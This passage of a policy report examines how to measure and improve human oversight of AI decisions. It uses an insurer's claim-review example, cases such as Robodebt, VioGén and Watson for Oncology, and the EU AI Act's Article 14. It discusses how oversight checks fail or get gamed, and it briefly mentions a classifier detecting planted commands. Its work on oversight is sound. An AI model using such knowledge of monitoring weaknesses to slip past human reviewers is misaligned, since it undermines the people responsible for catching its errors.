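The insurer's reviewers cost €40 an hour, but an hour spent on small claims prevents only €24 of loss. The insurer should therefore stop routine review of small claims, keep a random audit of them, and spend 100 hours a month on the large ones. Training would not help much, because the reviewers can already recognise most errors when they have time to look.

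### Which readings point to which remedy

| Readings together | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High catch rate on anchor cases, low in daily work, and too little time to check everything | Too many cases | Fewer cases |
| High catch rate on the cases reviewers examine, low allocation efficiency | Scrutiny goes to the wrong cases | Better routing |
| Low d′ on anchor cases, even with plenty of time | Reviewers cannot recognise the errors | Training or better evidence |
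| Good d′, enough time, precise but few overrides | The override threshold is too high | Quicker and safer overriding |
| d′ near 0 after training, or errors that cost less than checking | Review adds too little | Removing the review step |

Several of these faults can occur at once. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. This account comes from *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

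Giving advisers like these fewer cases would achieve little if their managers still forbade overrides. An organisation can test whether reviewers are holding back by letting them record doubts without consequences. If they record doubts about many of the AI's errors but override few, they are probably noticing the errors but not acting on them.

A remedy based on one measure can easily be wrong. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) matches about twenty metrics to remedies. One of them, the reliance slope, is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that they accept, which equals the catch rate minus the false override rate. For the insurer's team it is only about 7 percentage points. For a low slope, Lee proposes more training in telling right outputs from wrong ones and clearer information about the AI's uncertainty, but the anchor cases show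 that these reviewers need time instead. Lee's remedies are based on earlier research, and the paper does not test them.

All four measures also depend on the ground truth. The Supervisor's paper describes a study in which the European Commission's research centre examined whether oversight by 1,400 professionals corrected biased AI recommendations on hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If managers at the same company supplied the ground truth, reviewers who approved discriminatory decisions could score well on every measure.

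### The AI alone, people alone, and both together

The Supervisor's paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that people and machines work better together. It gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing assumed that an automatic system would handle routine stabiliser adjustments while pilots dealt with unusual situations. The pilots had too little training and information to override the system reliably when it pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. In several of the experiments already described, reviewers with an AI's help also did worse than the AI did alone.

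An organisation therefore needs to compare three arrangements: the AI alone, people alone, and both together. For the insurer's 400 large claims, the comparison might look like this, if people take 15 minutes per claim with or without the AI:

| Arrangement | Errors left | Loss from errors | Loss plus cost of review or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| People alone | 24 | €48,000 | €52,000 |
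| Both | 8 | €16,000 | €20,200 |

Review is clearly worth having here, but for the large and small claims together, the original arrangement left the insurer €5,000 a month worse off than having no review. It cost €8,000 in reviewers' time and €400 in settling overrides, and prevented only €3,400 of loss.

The comparison is fair only if each arrangement has the same budget. Without reviewers, the insurer could spend the €4,000 a month on checking the large claims another way, such as with a second automated check. That check would do better than the reviewers if it caught more than about 60% of the AI's errors. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, so an automated check can be a serious alternative to reviewers, at least for obvious dangers.

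The figures for people alone are the hardest to obtain. Lee takes them from the answers reviewers give before they see the AI's advice. This is convenient, but people who know advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer, which would make the AI's benefit look larger than it is. Assigning claims to the three arrangements at random avoids this problem. The insurer needs about 590 claims under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2%. With 400 large claims a month, the trial would take four to five months.

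Sometimes an organisation should remove the AI rather than the reviewer. The Supervisor's paper warns that organisations may use human oversight to justify deploying a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of which were unsafe. Its providers relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it. If reviewers cannot catch enough of an AI's serious errors, removing the review step makes sense only when the AI is acceptable without it.

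### When a measure becomes a target

Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Employees were responsible for checking the notices. According to the Supervisor's paper, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued more than their accuracy. Targets that measure the review itself can also distort it.

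A high agreement rate is a reason to measure the catch rate, and an override quota does not replace that measurement. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The Supervisor's paper says this raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgement. To prevent rubber-stamping, a manager might require officers to override at least 10% of recommendations. But if the system is wrong in only 4% of cases, even a perfect reviewer would have to make six wrong overrides for every four right ones. In domestic violence cases, some of those wrong overrides could leave a victim without protection.

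Minimum reading times cause a different problem because they can make the logs misleading. If the insurer required three minutes for each small claim, those claims would take 480 hours a month, more than twice the time available for all claims. Reviewers could comply only by opening several claims at once, and their logs would show careful reading that never happened. A short compulsory pause, like the one in *Adjust for Trust*, is less likely to have this effect, because nobody's performance rating depends on it.

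Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors, from an odd format or a colleague's warning. If their pay depends on catching them, they have a reason to override anything that looks like a test. Suppose a team catches 70% of planted errors and 60% of real ones in spring, then 95% of planted errors and 58% of real ones in autumn. Judged by planted errors alone, the team would seem to have improved greatly, although it got no better at catching real errors. Evaluators should therefore compare the two rates regularly and keep replacing the planted errors.

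The Supervisor's paper is more optimistic and recommends the airports' method for keeping reviewers of automated decisions alert and helping them learn. Becker and colleagues' experiments support the claim about alertness only for the kinds of target that the tests contain.

This pressure can affect any measure, but random audits of finished cases are harder to game than the others because reviewers don't know which cases the auditor will open. An organisation that must tie rewards to a measure could use those audits to estimate the loss the team prevents, and reward the team for that. Override rates, reading times and planted errors could then be used only to diagnose problems.

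### Monitoring reviewers as surveillance

The records used to detect careless review can also show how long someone paused, when they slowed down and where they looked. An employer could use these records to rank people or choose whom to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues raised this concern about their own proposal to plant errors, and it applies more strongly to continuous logging of gaze and speed.

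Such monitoring can also make the review worse. The Supervisor's paper argues that reviewers can use their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. Reviewers who believe that every slow case counts against them have a reason to approve quickly.

Lee recommends aggregating and anonymising the logs in privacy-sensitive settings. This protects reviewers if the organisation only wants to know how a large team is doing. It protects them less in a team of four, where colleagues can guess who is who, and full anonymity prevents comparing reviewers with their own earlier work. A possible compromise is to replace names with codes, give the key only to someone outside the management line, and show managers results for the whole team.

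*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Participants listed privacy among the technical challenges, with "double-blind oversight" as an example, but the report does not describe how that would work. They also considered writing a paper on the dual-use risks of oversight, meaning that people could use its tools for harm.

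The amount of data an organisation collects should depend on how much that data reveals about the quality of review. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the case for collecting gaze data is weak by this test. Planted errors reveal much more and require only a record of the reviewer's decisions.

The organisation also needs a rule for what happens after a miss. The Supervisor's paper cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to a system takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The paper recommends looking first at the design of the tools, the number of alerts and the pressure on staff. For the insurer's team, this would show that reviewers had about a third of the time they needed.

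### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
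- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

Most of these duties concern what a reviewer is able to do, and none sets a minimum catch rate, a maximum workload or any other numerical threshold. Reviewers could still approve everything even if a developer provided a clear warning about automation bias and a working override button. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

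The organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained in a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

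Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of the draft European standard on human oversight. It has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload and conflict, on reaction times and on reviewing decisions afterwards. The first two come closest to over-reliance and cognitive load. Its headings do not include override precision, how reviewers divide their time or whether they improve. DIN says the draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

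ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft international standard, also gives guidance on human oversight. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from the Spanish AI agency AESIA, gives practical recommendations to use until European standards are ready. The amended Act also provides for European Commission guidelines on applying Article 14, and these could specify what evidence of effective oversight is enough.

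Regulators will need this kind of evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that a requirement for effective oversight is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can check in minutes that an override button works, but needs planted errors or audited cases to find out whether reviewers use it at the right times. The Supervisor's paper describes the need for standard metrics as urgent, though it does not offer a legal interpretation or an official policy position.

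### Two proposals for a common framework

Lee divides the metrics into four families: the results of decisions, reliance on the AI, harm, and learning over time. An organisation can calculate most of these metrics from the reviewer's first answer, the AI's output, the final decision and the ground truth.

Reviewer C from the earlier example shows how the first family works. C's first answers were right in 85% of cases, the AI was right in 90%, and C's final answers were right in 91%. The "team gain" is 6 points over the person alone but only 1 point over the AI alone. In 95% of cases, at least one of C and the AI was right at first. Lee calls the 4-point gap between 91% and 95% "regret", meaning the errors C could have avoided by always choosing correctly between the two answers. Nobody could do that perfectly, so regret overstates what training might achieve.

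Lee's reliance slope changes with the override threshold, even if the reviewer's discrimination stays the same. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 has a slope of 68 points at a threshold of 0 (84% − 16%) and 48 points at a threshold of 1 (50% − 2%). Lee suggests tracking the slope over time to measure learning, but a drop like this would mean only that the reviewer had become more reluctant to override.

The "calibration gap" can reward overconfidence. It is the average difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time. One always reports 80% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.32. The other always claims to be certain and scores 0.20. If each difference is squared before averaging, the calibrated person does better, with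 0.16 against 0.20.

Lee's framework has no measure of cognitive load, of how reviewers divide their time among cases, or of what the review costs. It would show that the insurer's team missed most of the AI's errors, but not that the team had too little time or spent 92% of it on small claims.

The seminar's evaluation group covered some of this ground. Langer and colleagues list its proposed metrics at four levels:

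- the organisation, including its documentation and costs
- the reviewers, including their knowledge, motivation, efficiency and cognitive load
- the AI system, including its performance with and without oversight
- the tools that support reviewers, including how well they help to detect problems

For interventions, the group added measures of how long it took to resolve a problem and whether reviewers followed the agreed procedure. It also recommended combining numbers with interviews and other qualitative evidence, which could reveal a ban on overrides that doesn't appear in any log.

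This list is broader than Lee's but much less exact, since it contains no formulas. It compares the AI with and without oversight but leaves out people working without the AI. It has no specific measure of whether reviewers learn, though the report's summary mentions long-term performance. Another group at the seminar named attention management as a challenge, but the evaluation group's list has no measure of which cases receive the most scrutiny. An organisation that adopted both frameworks would still have to add allocation efficiency or a similar measure.

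Neither framework sets a threshold for sufficient oversight. The seminar's legal group concluded that any such threshold requires a normative judgement. Even with the best arrangement in the example, the insurer gets about eight large claims wrong every month, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.
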